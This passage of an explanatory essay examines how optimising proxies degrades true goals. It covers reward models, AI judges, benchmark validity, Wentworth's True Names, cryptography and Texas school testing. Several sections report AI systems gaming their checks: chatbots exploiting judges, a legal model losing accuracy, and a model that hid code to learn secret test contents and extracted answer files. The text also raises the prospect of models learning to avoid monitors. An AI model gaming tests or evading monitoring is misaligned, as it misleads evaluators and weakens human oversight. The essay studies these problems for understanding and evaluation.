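| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy alone made things worse in every case, but adding the best penalty led to an improvement each time. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the best penalty strength they tried, which would be harder to choose for someone who could measure only the proxy. Staying near familiar behaviour also ruled out most of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation, where training directly on the true value reached −2.65, far better than training on the proxy with any penalty.

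The penalty's success also depends on which kind of unusual behaviour it targets. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A program could give slightly less insulin than usual in each dose, and these small reductions could add up until patients had dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual glucose levels improved on the base policy, but penalising unusual doses did not.

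For the chatbot, the "true" value was again the score from a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train directly on that score because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### Better proxies and stronger judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra training data helps. They repeated the earlier set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the n that gave the highest gold score, so their results show the largest gain possible from that proxy with best-of-n.

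They predicted that this gain would grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. In their model, answers have normally distributed values, and the expected value of the best of N answers grows roughly as √(2 log N). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore increase the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. The amount of optimisation a proxy can support, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

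The prediction fitted the experiments well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences.

Developers can also collect fresh judgements as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and his colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from one round to ten would then help as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an analysis with a similar result, in which retraining slows the damage but each round helps less than the one before.

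Some developers now replace the single learned score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a chatbot using such a judge, then checked the chatbot's answers with a panel of three of the strongest models available at the time. The panel was stricter, crediting a criterion only if all three models agreed that the answer met it. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as the truth, because the panel's members agreed only imperfectly with human graders.

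*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together research on unreliable judges, reports that when a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

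The strong judge fixed errors in applying the rubric, but it could not reward qualities that the rubric left out. Better measurement helps when a proxy is badly measured, but not when it omits relevant features. However, the judges that preferred the original answers were also AIs, and doctors or patients may have different preferences.

Not every flaw in a judge does harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, in which researchers deliberately built eight biases into judges. Training led to the exploitation of six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but not the other two. Using a stronger judge can also shift the problem elsewhere. When researchers trained chatbots against judges that reason before they mark, the chatbots learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too.

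The effect of optimising a proxy is easier to judge against an outcome that doesn't depend on another model's judgement, such as whether the answer to a legal question is correct. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal reasoning model on 320 questions before and after training on a proxy reward. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Meanwhile, the model's answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper's title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that the model may have lost much of its accuracy by avoiding definite answers.

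The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while the proxy reward rose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on divergence would have prevented the damage. These results come from one model with one badly designed reward, but the loss of accuracy is too large to be chance.

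Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which someone revised the written instructions for a system that identifies defects. The share of the system's explanations that an AI judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the system had started using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. Because the proxy improved without any loss of the true value it was meant to track, this is a wasted improvement rather than proxy failure in Neth's sense.

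### A test score as a proxy for ability

A test of an AI system is useful if passing it requires the ability we care about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks and estimates each model's *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

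GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways to pass tests without doing the task as intended. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) counts such behaviour as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

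The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is counted can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if we leave those tasks out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

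Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure shows how often the model completed tasks as intended, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly had it found no shortcut. Counting it as success shows how often the model could get work past this particular checker, but that is a poor guide to how it would do on jobs without the same flaws. Leaving it out removes the tasks on which the model chose to cheat, which may differ from the rest. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

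METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it judged GPT-5.6 Sol from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

The evaluation shows that a test can give usable estimates for earlier models but not for a later one that is better at exploiting the test, or more inclined to. It doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to do the tasks honestly, or how often it would cheat in ordinary work. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

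OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of the review. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust independent oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It also credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, since that could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The number of incidents that monitors detect is a proxy for how a model behaves, and training a model to reduce that number could make the proxy less accurate.

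## Whether any definition can withstand optimisation

So many examples of proxy failure could lead a reader to conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will fail if people optimise it hard enough. An old story about a Soviet nail factory has the same moral. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding weight, it produced nails like lumps of steel.

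John Wentworth retells the story in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. He argues that people sometimes find a mathematical definition that captures a concept so well that it keeps working however hard anyone optimises against it. He calls such a definition a *True Name*. He thinks so many people assume that finding one is impossible because the skill is rare. He wants True Names for concepts such as goals and abstraction because he expects future AI systems to optimise very hard.

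### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off faint radio signals. Its designers want to stop an eavesdropper from using those signals to learn what is happening inside. They might begin by making sure that the radio signal Y has zero correlation with the internal signal X, where

correlation = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y).

Here E is an average and σ is a standard deviation. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two signals follow a straight-line relationship. If it is zero, no straight line helps predict one signal from the other, but a curve might.

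Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y = X². The average of X is zero. The product XY is X³, which equals X for these three values, so its average is also zero. The correlation is therefore zero, and the device passes the designers' test. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that X is 0, and one who picks up a 1 knows that X is either −1 or 1. Someone guessing X would be right one time in three without the radio signal and two times in three with it.

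The eavesdropper could discover the relationship by squaring both signals before comparing them, because X² and Y² are perfectly correlated. In Wentworth's story, the adversary breaks the device with "fourth-order statistics", averages of products of four terms, such as X²Y².

The designers should have aimed for zero mutual information, the measure that the information bottleneck uses. Its formula is

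I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum covers every possible pair of values. It is zero only if P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for every pair, which means that X and Y are independent. In the example, an eavesdropper starts with log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty about X. A radio signal of 0 removes all of it, and a signal of 1, which is twice as likely, leaves one bit. The average left over is 0.667 bits, so Y carries 0.918 bits about X.

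If the mutual information is zero, the probabilities for X are the same whatever the radio signal is, so no calculation using the signal can do better than a guess made without it. This holds for every method of eavesdropping, including those not yet invented, so an adversary gains nothing by searching for a better one. Zero correlation ruled out only one family of methods.

### Can a real device meet the definition?

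One reader of Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite amount of data. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but anyone who estimated their mutual information from these flips would get 0.918 bits, as much as in the example above. With more flips, the estimate shrinks to roughly 0.72 bits divided by the number of flips, but no finite number of flips can prove that the true value is zero. The reader added that the mutual information would never be exactly zero in a physical device.

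Wentworth replied that a measure which is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, and that trouble comes from measures that fail to generalise. A small amount of mutual information likewise does little harm. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if the radio signal carries at most a millionth of a bit about X, no method can raise an eavesdropper's chance of guessing X by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Even a correlation of exactly zero guarantees no such limit. But small leaks of information can add up. A device that leaks a millionth of a bit about the same password every time someone uses it could leak a whole bit after a million uses.

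He also pointed out that designers can look inside their device and don't have to infer everything from samples. He compared this to programming, where no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers still write programs that they know will stop. The critic thought this comparison failed because we don't have the source code for the physical world. Another reader took a middle view, arguing that engineers know a good deal about how hardware behaves and can add enough lead shielding to bring a leak within tolerance. However, that reader assumed there was no intelligent and resourceful adversary, which is a large concession because the example involves one.

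Designers also have to apply the definition to everything an eavesdropper can observe, taken together. Suppose the device holds a secret bit, its radio signal is a random bit, and its power consumption is high only if those two bits differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power consumption alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. A designer who checked each separately would find zero mutual information with the secret both times and miss the leak.

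One reader of the post distinguished two ways a device can fail. Its designers may overlook a channel, such as the device's vibrations, or they may fail to foresee how someone would exploit a channel they knew about. A good definition deals with the second problem and gives designers a better idea of where to look for overlooked channels.

### Recognising the right definition

Wentworth first described a True Name as a sufficiently "precise" formulation. A reader objected that precision wasn't what mattered, and that even robustness was only a consequence of having the right concept. The reader noted that resistance to pushing is an effect of inertia, not a definition of it. Wentworth largely agreed and changed "precise" to "robust", though he thought robustness might be enough to identify a True Name.

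The distinction matters because nobody can test a definition under every possible kind of pressure, so we need some other reason to trust it. Wentworth's "acid test" is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties we expect of the concept. For example, we can measure force by how far a spring stretches, but we trust the concept largely because force reliably equals mass times acceleration. Mutual information passes a similar test, since it also determines how fast people can send messages reliably through a noisy channel.

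### The one-time pad

Cryptography has a real example of a definition under sustained attack. To use a one-time pad, a clerk turns a message into digits and adds a random digit from the pad to each, dropping any tens. If the message digit is 7 and the pad digit is 5, the clerk sends 2. The recipient has a copy of the pad and subtracts the 5.

An eavesdropper who intercepts the 2 learns nothing, because every possible message digit would produce a 2 with exactly one pad digit, and all ten pad digits are equally likely. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a cipher is perfectly secret exactly when

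P(cryptogram | message) = P(cryptogram)

for every message and cryptogram. The two then have zero mutual information. He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages, so heavy users need an enormous supply of random digits.

Soviet intelligence used such pads during the Second World War, but American codebreakers still read some of its telegrams. According to *Venona Story*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Soviets turned words into numbers with a codebook and then added numbers from a pad. In October 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock found weaknesses in the system. The pads' manufacturer had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to the NSA's *VENONA An Overview*. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests that wartime pressure probably caused the duplication, and adds that the Soviets distributed the duplicates in a way that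 kept users from noticing them.

Using a page twice is dangerous because subtracting one cryptogram from the other cancels the pad. If the message digits are 7 and 4 and the pad digit is 5 both times, the clerks send 2 and 9. Subtracting 9 from 2, again ignoring tens, gives 3, which is also 7 minus 4. One cryptogram alone still reveals nothing, but anyone with both can find the difference between the messages. Even then, Hatch notes, recovering the messages was not guaranteed.

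The codebreakers translated about 3,000 messages. They could read 1.8 per cent of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow for 1942, 15 per cent for 1943 and 49 per cent for 1944. The NSA attributes the rise to increasing duplication, although the earlier codebook was also harder to break. Where the Soviets had used a page only once, the translations mark the text as "unrecoverable". Those passages were still secret when work ended in 1980.

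The case doesn't refute Shannon's theorem, which assumes a fresh random key. That assumption failed, not the definition. This is still an improvement on zero correlation, because a device can meet every condition of that test and still leak. Shannon's proof gives the conditions under which messages are safe, but cipher clerks can't use it to check whether those conditions hold, such as whether the factory has printed the same page twice.

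The KGB also wanted more than secrecy in transit. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, one of its couriers, went to the FBI and named government employees who were passing documents to the Soviets. A perfect cipher could not have prevented this. Zero mutual information between message and cryptogram exactly defines one kind of secrecy, but it is only a proxy for the safety of a spy network.

### Turner's dissent

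Alex Turner, another researcher who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, doubts that decision-makers need values that can survive optimisation. He thinks of values as influences on decisions. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both will probably do well at school without having to find a perfect definition of education and maximise it.

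Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about whether she judges that he is working hard, or about the work itself. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to look for any plan that would fool her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. If he cares about the work, fooling himself into believing he had worked would defeat his purpose. He uses his values to help choose which plans to consider, and he has no reason to search for plans that exploit flaws in those values.

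Turner accepts that the second child can still make mistakes. The child might read about brain surgery, wrongly decide that it would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. But he would come across such errors by accident, whereas the first child would look for them.

Critics reply that the decision-maker's values may differ from ours. What an AI's designers regard as exploiting a loophole might seem to the AI like an excellent idea. Similarly, if the child values work but not sleep, he may sincerely work until he is ill. Turner's argument gives a good reason not to reward someone for producing high evaluations, and it shows that how robust a value needs to be depends on how its owner searches for plans. But it doesn't remove the risk of handing decisions to someone whose values leave out part of our own. His account of how the second child would think is also speculative,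 as he acknowledges.

### From information to health and welfare

One sound example refutes the claim that every definition fails under optimisation, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will find a robust definition of health or welfare. Once we specify the signals and their probabilities, there is a definite fact about whether one signal carries information about the other. People disagree, however, about whether a longer life with more pain is healthier, and a proof can't settle that disagreement.

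Preferences raise a similar problem. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that people's present preferences are often inconsistent, so an AI can't satisfy them all. Telling it instead to produce results people will approve of afterwards would give it a reason to change what they approve of.

Wentworth thinks subjects often look messy only because nobody has found the right way to describe them. As a student he believed biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he had been wrong. Force and temperature were also vague ideas before they were defined precisely. These examples justify some hope, but they are all successes, and they leave out any concepts that never received a robust definition.

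Some natural definitions of a group's welfare are impossible. Suppose three people rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Another reader concluded from this that someone searching for the True Name of one concept may find a sound definition of a different one.

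Parts of a concept may still be easier to define than the whole. A heart drug can suppress premature beats without saving anyone. Survival is a much safer measure because it is part of what the drug is for, although it leaves out pain and disability.

Wentworth also suggests that we may not need to define a value if we can find a process that reliably produces it. Competition and reputation largely solved the problem of making good nails without a planner who could define a good nail. When a critic replied that this works only under certain conditions, Wentworth answered that those conditions can be found in economic theory. One is that buyers can tell good products from bad. A carpenter can tell that a nail is bad as soon as he hits it, but doctors needed a large trial to discover that two heart drugs were increasing deaths.

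## How to tell a faithful abstraction from a proxy that looks right

Measures of health or education are rarely quick to check, but people can still run several checks before relying on one. Schulte and Aston (2025), in *Towards principled adequacy for purpose in choosing evaluation methods*, argue that evaluators should choose methods to suit the evaluation's purpose instead of looking for a single gold standard. It makes sense to start with checks that need only some thought, and to move on to those that need new data if the stakes justify the expense.

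### Stating the purpose and the cases

Anyone who plans to use a summary should first write down the questions it has to answer, because purposes often sound clearer than they are. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker gives the example of explaining how a drug inhibits activity in one part of the brain, where success depends on what counts as an explanation. "How good is this school?" is unclear in the same way. A parent may want to know how much their child would learn there, while a minister may want to know whether this year's ten-year-olds read better than those of four years ago. An average test score might answer the minister's question but not the parent's, because a school can get high scores by admitting children who already read well.

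The next step is to list the cases the summary has to cover, including those people will create by acting on it. If a ministry plans to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, it will be using scores from schools where teachers know their pay depends on them. One way to find such cases is to work out the easiest way for each person affected by the measure to raise it. A teacher might raise test scores by having pupils practise past papers, or by encouraging weak pupils to stay at home on the day of the test.

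This step takes little effort, and it can reveal that a measure tracks something other than what was intended. It can't show that the measure tracks the right thing well, and people will overlook some cases. Few programmers, for instance, would have thought to list a program that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading the same rows.

### Looking for cases the summary wrongly merges

The next step is to look for two cases that have the same summary but need different answers for the purpose at hand. One such pair shows that the summary is insufficient for that purpose. Two patients with a total cholesterol of 170 are such a pair if one has raised LDL and the other has raised HDL.

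A systematic way to test a summary is to imagine changing each feature it leaves out, while the summary stays the same, and ask whether the change would matter to the person using it. If the tunnels between Brixton and Cockfosters wound twice as much, passengers would still board the same trains and change at the same station, so the diagram can draw the lines straight without losing anything they need. But if two schools had the same average score and one had spent the spring term on past papers, a parent would want to tell them apart and couldn't do so from the score. It also helps to go back to the easiest ways of raising the measure and check whether each would bring more of what the measure stands for.

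An hour with someone who knows the subject may be enough to find a pair. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the searcher may not have imagined the right case. The search is better done by people other than the measure's designers, who have probably dealt with the cases that occurred to them. People who would profit from beating the measure will search harder.

### Letting a computer find the pairs

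Computer scientists can automate this search if they have a full description of the system. One way to prove that a chip will never do certain things is to have a program examine every state the chip can reach. But a chip with 500 latches, each storing a one or a zero, has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 151 digits. Engineers therefore merge many states into one and check the smaller model. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a way for the program to find which states should have stayed separate.

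Their simplest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green, then to yellow, then back to red. Suppose we want to prove that the light will always turn red again. We merge green and yellow into a single state called "go". The merged model has a step from one state to another whenever the original has a step between any of the states they represent. Since green leads to yellow and yellow leads to red, "go" can lead either to itself or to red.

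In the merged model, the light can reach "go" and stay there forever. The program reports this sequence as a counterexample, then tries to follow it in the full system. There, the light turns from red to green, then yellow, and then has to turn red again, so the counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that only the merging made it possible. The program splits "go" into green and yellow, checks again, and finds that the light always returns to red.

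In this small example the split restores the full system, but in a large system most merged states can stay merged, because the program separates only those that caused the false alarm. In another of the paper's examples, twelve states form four groups of three, and the merged model contains a path through all four groups. The full system can get as far as state 9 in the third group, but only state 7 leads to the fourth. Putting states 7 and 9 in different groups removes the false path.

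The merged model allows everything the full system can do, and perhaps more, so it can err only by allowing too much. If the light can't avoid red in the merged model, it can't avoid red in the full system either. The same holds for other statements about what happens on every possible path, but not for statements that something *can* happen, since the merged model wrongly allowed the light to stay at "go".

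Even with a full description, the search can take a long time. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest adequate set of splits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so their program uses a quick approximation. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, which two existing programs had failed to check. After three rounds of splitting, the new program found an error that nobody had noticed. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600, and the program could not detect anything lost in that step. It also checks only the properties that somebody has written down.

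### Direct and indirect tests

Nobody has a full description of a school or a river delta, so evaluators usually have to test a summary by using it. But sometimes they can reject it from its design alone. Parker gives the example of a climate model that leaves out movement within the ocean, so it can't be used to find out how warming will change that movement.

In a *direct test*, evaluators use the summary for its real purpose, in the circumstances where people will rely on it, and see how often it succeeds. For example, to find out whether a model predicts wind turbine output accurately enough, they can compare a sample of its predictions with the actual output. Parker notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the sample's size and on whether it is random or unusually easy or hard. A method that fails one time in twenty has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 59 random tests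 in a row, so even a perfect record of that length can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent.

Testing a model directly may be undesirable or impossible. For example, a direct test of a model that predicts where radioactive material would go after a breach at a nuclear reactor would require a breach. Evaluators may instead use an *indirect test*, checking the model in other circumstances, such as the spread of other materials in other places. If the land there is flatter than the land around the reactor, success is only weak evidence that the model's predictions for the reactor are correct.

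The team that studied the Rhine delta had to use indirect tests, because most of the futures it modelled will never happen. It ran the model for past years and checked whether the simulated water levels in important lakes were on the right side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins. It also altered the dikes in the model and checked whether experts and local stakeholders found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. The dike test is valuable because the team wanted to compare policies, and a model can fit past data while getting the effects of interventions wrong. But expert opinion is only a stand-in for what would happen. Parker adds that the team did not explain why passing all its checks was enough.

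The difference between direct and indirect tests matters for any measure that people plan to reward. Suppose researchers find that scores on a reading test agree well with teachers' judgements in a year when nobody's pay depends on the scores. Their study directly tests the score as a source of information. Once pay depends on the score, the study is only an indirect test, because the score is now used in different circumstances and the study has no evidence about whether the new incentive would make the measure fail.

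### Construct validity

When nobody can observe a target directly, evaluators may only be able to compare a measure with other measures. Psychologists have long had this problem with personality traits. They try to establish *construct validity*, an idea that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains it as whether measurements accurately reflect the phenomena they are meant to measure.

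In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the results. A measure has *convergent validity* if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates less strongly with measures of different things. Suppose a school assesses reading and arithmetic, each with a multiple-choice test and an interview. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.8 but the two measures of reading correlate at only 0.4, the scores may reflect skill at multiple choice more than skill at reading or arithmetic.

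In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety (including bias) and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

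Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, by contrast, often agreed as closely as those for the same concept. The benchmark BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but its rankings agreed more with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. A developer might therefore raise a model's BBQ-accuracy by improving its reasoning without reducing its bias. This would be easy to miss, because companies often report no other bias result for new commercial models.

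These comparisons can't show what a benchmark measures. If two bias benchmarks give conflicting results, one may be faulty, or they may measure different kinds of bias. Desai and colleagues also had no benchmark proven valid to compare the others against.

Agreement can also mislead, because two measures may share a cause. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both tend to increase with age. In AI, model size can be the shared cause. Kearns finds that standard statistical methods for extracting a few general abilities from many benchmark scores often produce little more than a proxy for model size. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than a rival method that did not account for measurement error.

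Correlation studies take fairly little work if the scores already exist, and they can identify a measure named for something it doesn't measure. But a proxy that correlates with its target will pass them as long as nobody is optimising it.

### Audit tests

Evaluators use an *audit test* to look for damage that optimisation has done to a measure. After people have had time to raise the measure, evaluators check whether a second measure of the same thing, which nobody was rewarded for raising, has risen too.

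School testing is a well-known example. In the 1990s Texas judged pupils and schools by its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and head teachers' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texan pupils' results in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that samples of pupils across the country take with no consequences for them or their teachers. Because the two tests use different scales, the gains are given in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49,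 and black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils. For comparison, reading scores in small and large classes differed by about 0.25 in a Tennessee study.

The NAEP reading gains were also much like those in the rest of the country, as were the eighth-grade maths gains. In fourth-grade maths, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43. This was much less than the rise in TAAS scores but clearly more than the national average, which suggests that some of the improvement in maths was real. The maths comparisons are less exact than the reading one because, as Klein and colleagues note, the NAEP gains cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains 1994 to 1998.

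The tests also gave different results on inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between black and white fourth-graders in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap had narrowed substantially, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues had also given three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. The table shows some of the correlations, for individual pupils and for schools' average scores.

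| Tests compared | Pupils | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and Stanford maths | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Practical science and Stanford maths | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TAAS maths and Stanford maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging scores by school usually strengthens such correlations, because individual luck cancels out, and it did for the tests without stakes. But schools' averages in TAAS maths were almost uncorrelated with their averages in another maths test. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The schools also weren't chosen to represent Texas, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. Among individual pupils, TAAS maths also did badly on Campbell and Fiske's comparison, since it correlated much more closely with TAAS reading than with another maths test.

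### Rival explanations of the Texas results

Klein and colleagues suggested that schools had prepared pupils narrowly for TAAS. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's were very similar, so teachers could drill pupils in answering them. In surveys, teachers reported spending a lot of class time preparing pupils for the test. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether this preparation caused the difference.

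Texas wrote TAAS to match its own curriculum, whereas a national panel decided what NAEP should cover. If teachers had become better at teaching the Texas curriculum, pupils might have learnt things that NAEP doesn't test. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, but they doubted that reading and maths could differ so much between Texas and elsewhere.

Pupils may also try less hard when a test doesn't count. This would lower NAEP scores without affecting the gains, as long as their effort stayed about the same each year. Effort could explain part of the difference if pupils tried harder on TAAS as its consequences became clearer.

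Changes in who took the tests would have had the opposite effect. The education researcher Walt Haney found that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from the tests, and that more pupils were dropping out or repeating a year. These changes tend to raise average scores, so the real progress behind the NAEP gains may have been even smaller than it looked.

Finally, TAAS may have been too easy for some pupils. In the 20 schools, 9 per cent of pupils got 95 per cent of the maths questions right, which left them little room to improve. White pupils tended to score higher, so this could have made the gap between white and minority pupils seem to close faster than it did. But an easy test can't explain the large overall gains, because limiting how much top pupils can improve makes the overall gains smaller.

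Narrow preparation still seems the most likely main cause, though these data can't show how much of the extra gain it explains. Klein and colleagues also cite studies by Daniel Koretz and others, including a 1998 study of Kentucky's state test, that found inflated scores elsewhere.

A few months earlier, another study from RAND, the research organisation where Klein's team worked, had praised Texan pupils' progress on NAEP. That study, by David Grissmer and colleagues, compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and did not test whether TAAS gains matched NAEP gains. Texas could therefore have had better schools than other states and also a state test that exaggerated how fast they were improving, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two studies as in direct conflict.

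An audit requires a second good test and someone independent to run it. NAEP doesn't test every subject each year, and it gives no results for individual schools, so it could not show which schools had inflated scores. Rewards also must not depend on the second test. If Texas had started paying teachers according to NAEP, it would have needed another audit to check the NAEP scores. The two tests may also leave out the same things. If schools cut art lessons to make time for maths, scores could rise on both TAAS and NAEP, and the audit would not detect the loss.

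### When only a proxy is available

Someone who discovers that a measure is a proxy may have nothing better to replace it with. Neth considers several ways to limit the damage, including changing the proxy over time. In a version by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the changes depend on each feature's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much true value we gain by putting slightly more resources into it. At each stage, the proxy includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while everything else stays fixed. Resources then move from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

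We can try this on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation website, which starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so raising a feature by a given amount uses up less of that limit when the feature is low. Suppose the designers first maximise revenue plus diversity while holding the other two fixed, which brings revenue and diversity to about 5 each. They then do the same with engagement and well-being, which leaves all four features at about 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. Maximising revenue plus engagement throughout gave a total of only 14.1.

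Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true value, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to hold all the other features fixed, including any they couldn't measure. The proof also relies on Compactness, the condition Neth rejects. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. Klein and colleagues similarly recommend that schools replace fixed papers with computer tests that draw on thousands of questions. This would make it harder to drill pupils in a few types of question, as long as the questions cover the subject broadly.

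Neth uses the same idea to defend people who "move the goalposts" in debates about AI. When a system passes some test of intelligence, sceptics often reply that passing it isn't what they meant by "intelligence". Neth thinks this is reasonable if the test was only a proxy and the system passed it without having general intelligence. That seems right if the sceptics can explain what the test left out. If they can't, it's hard to see what would change their minds.

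Another remedy is to require good results on several proxies at once, which helps if their errors are independent. If one reading in 1,000 contains a blunder, two independent readings of the same candidate will both contain one only about once in a million. But Neth points out that a set of proxies can still leave out something important if nobody can measure it. In his example of happiness and beauty, a second survey of happiness would not protect beauty.

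The least demanding remedy is to stop when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization". On the path described earlier, which starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty, someone who noticed at once that the total was falling would stop at about 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If true value falls from the start, stopping only limits the loss.

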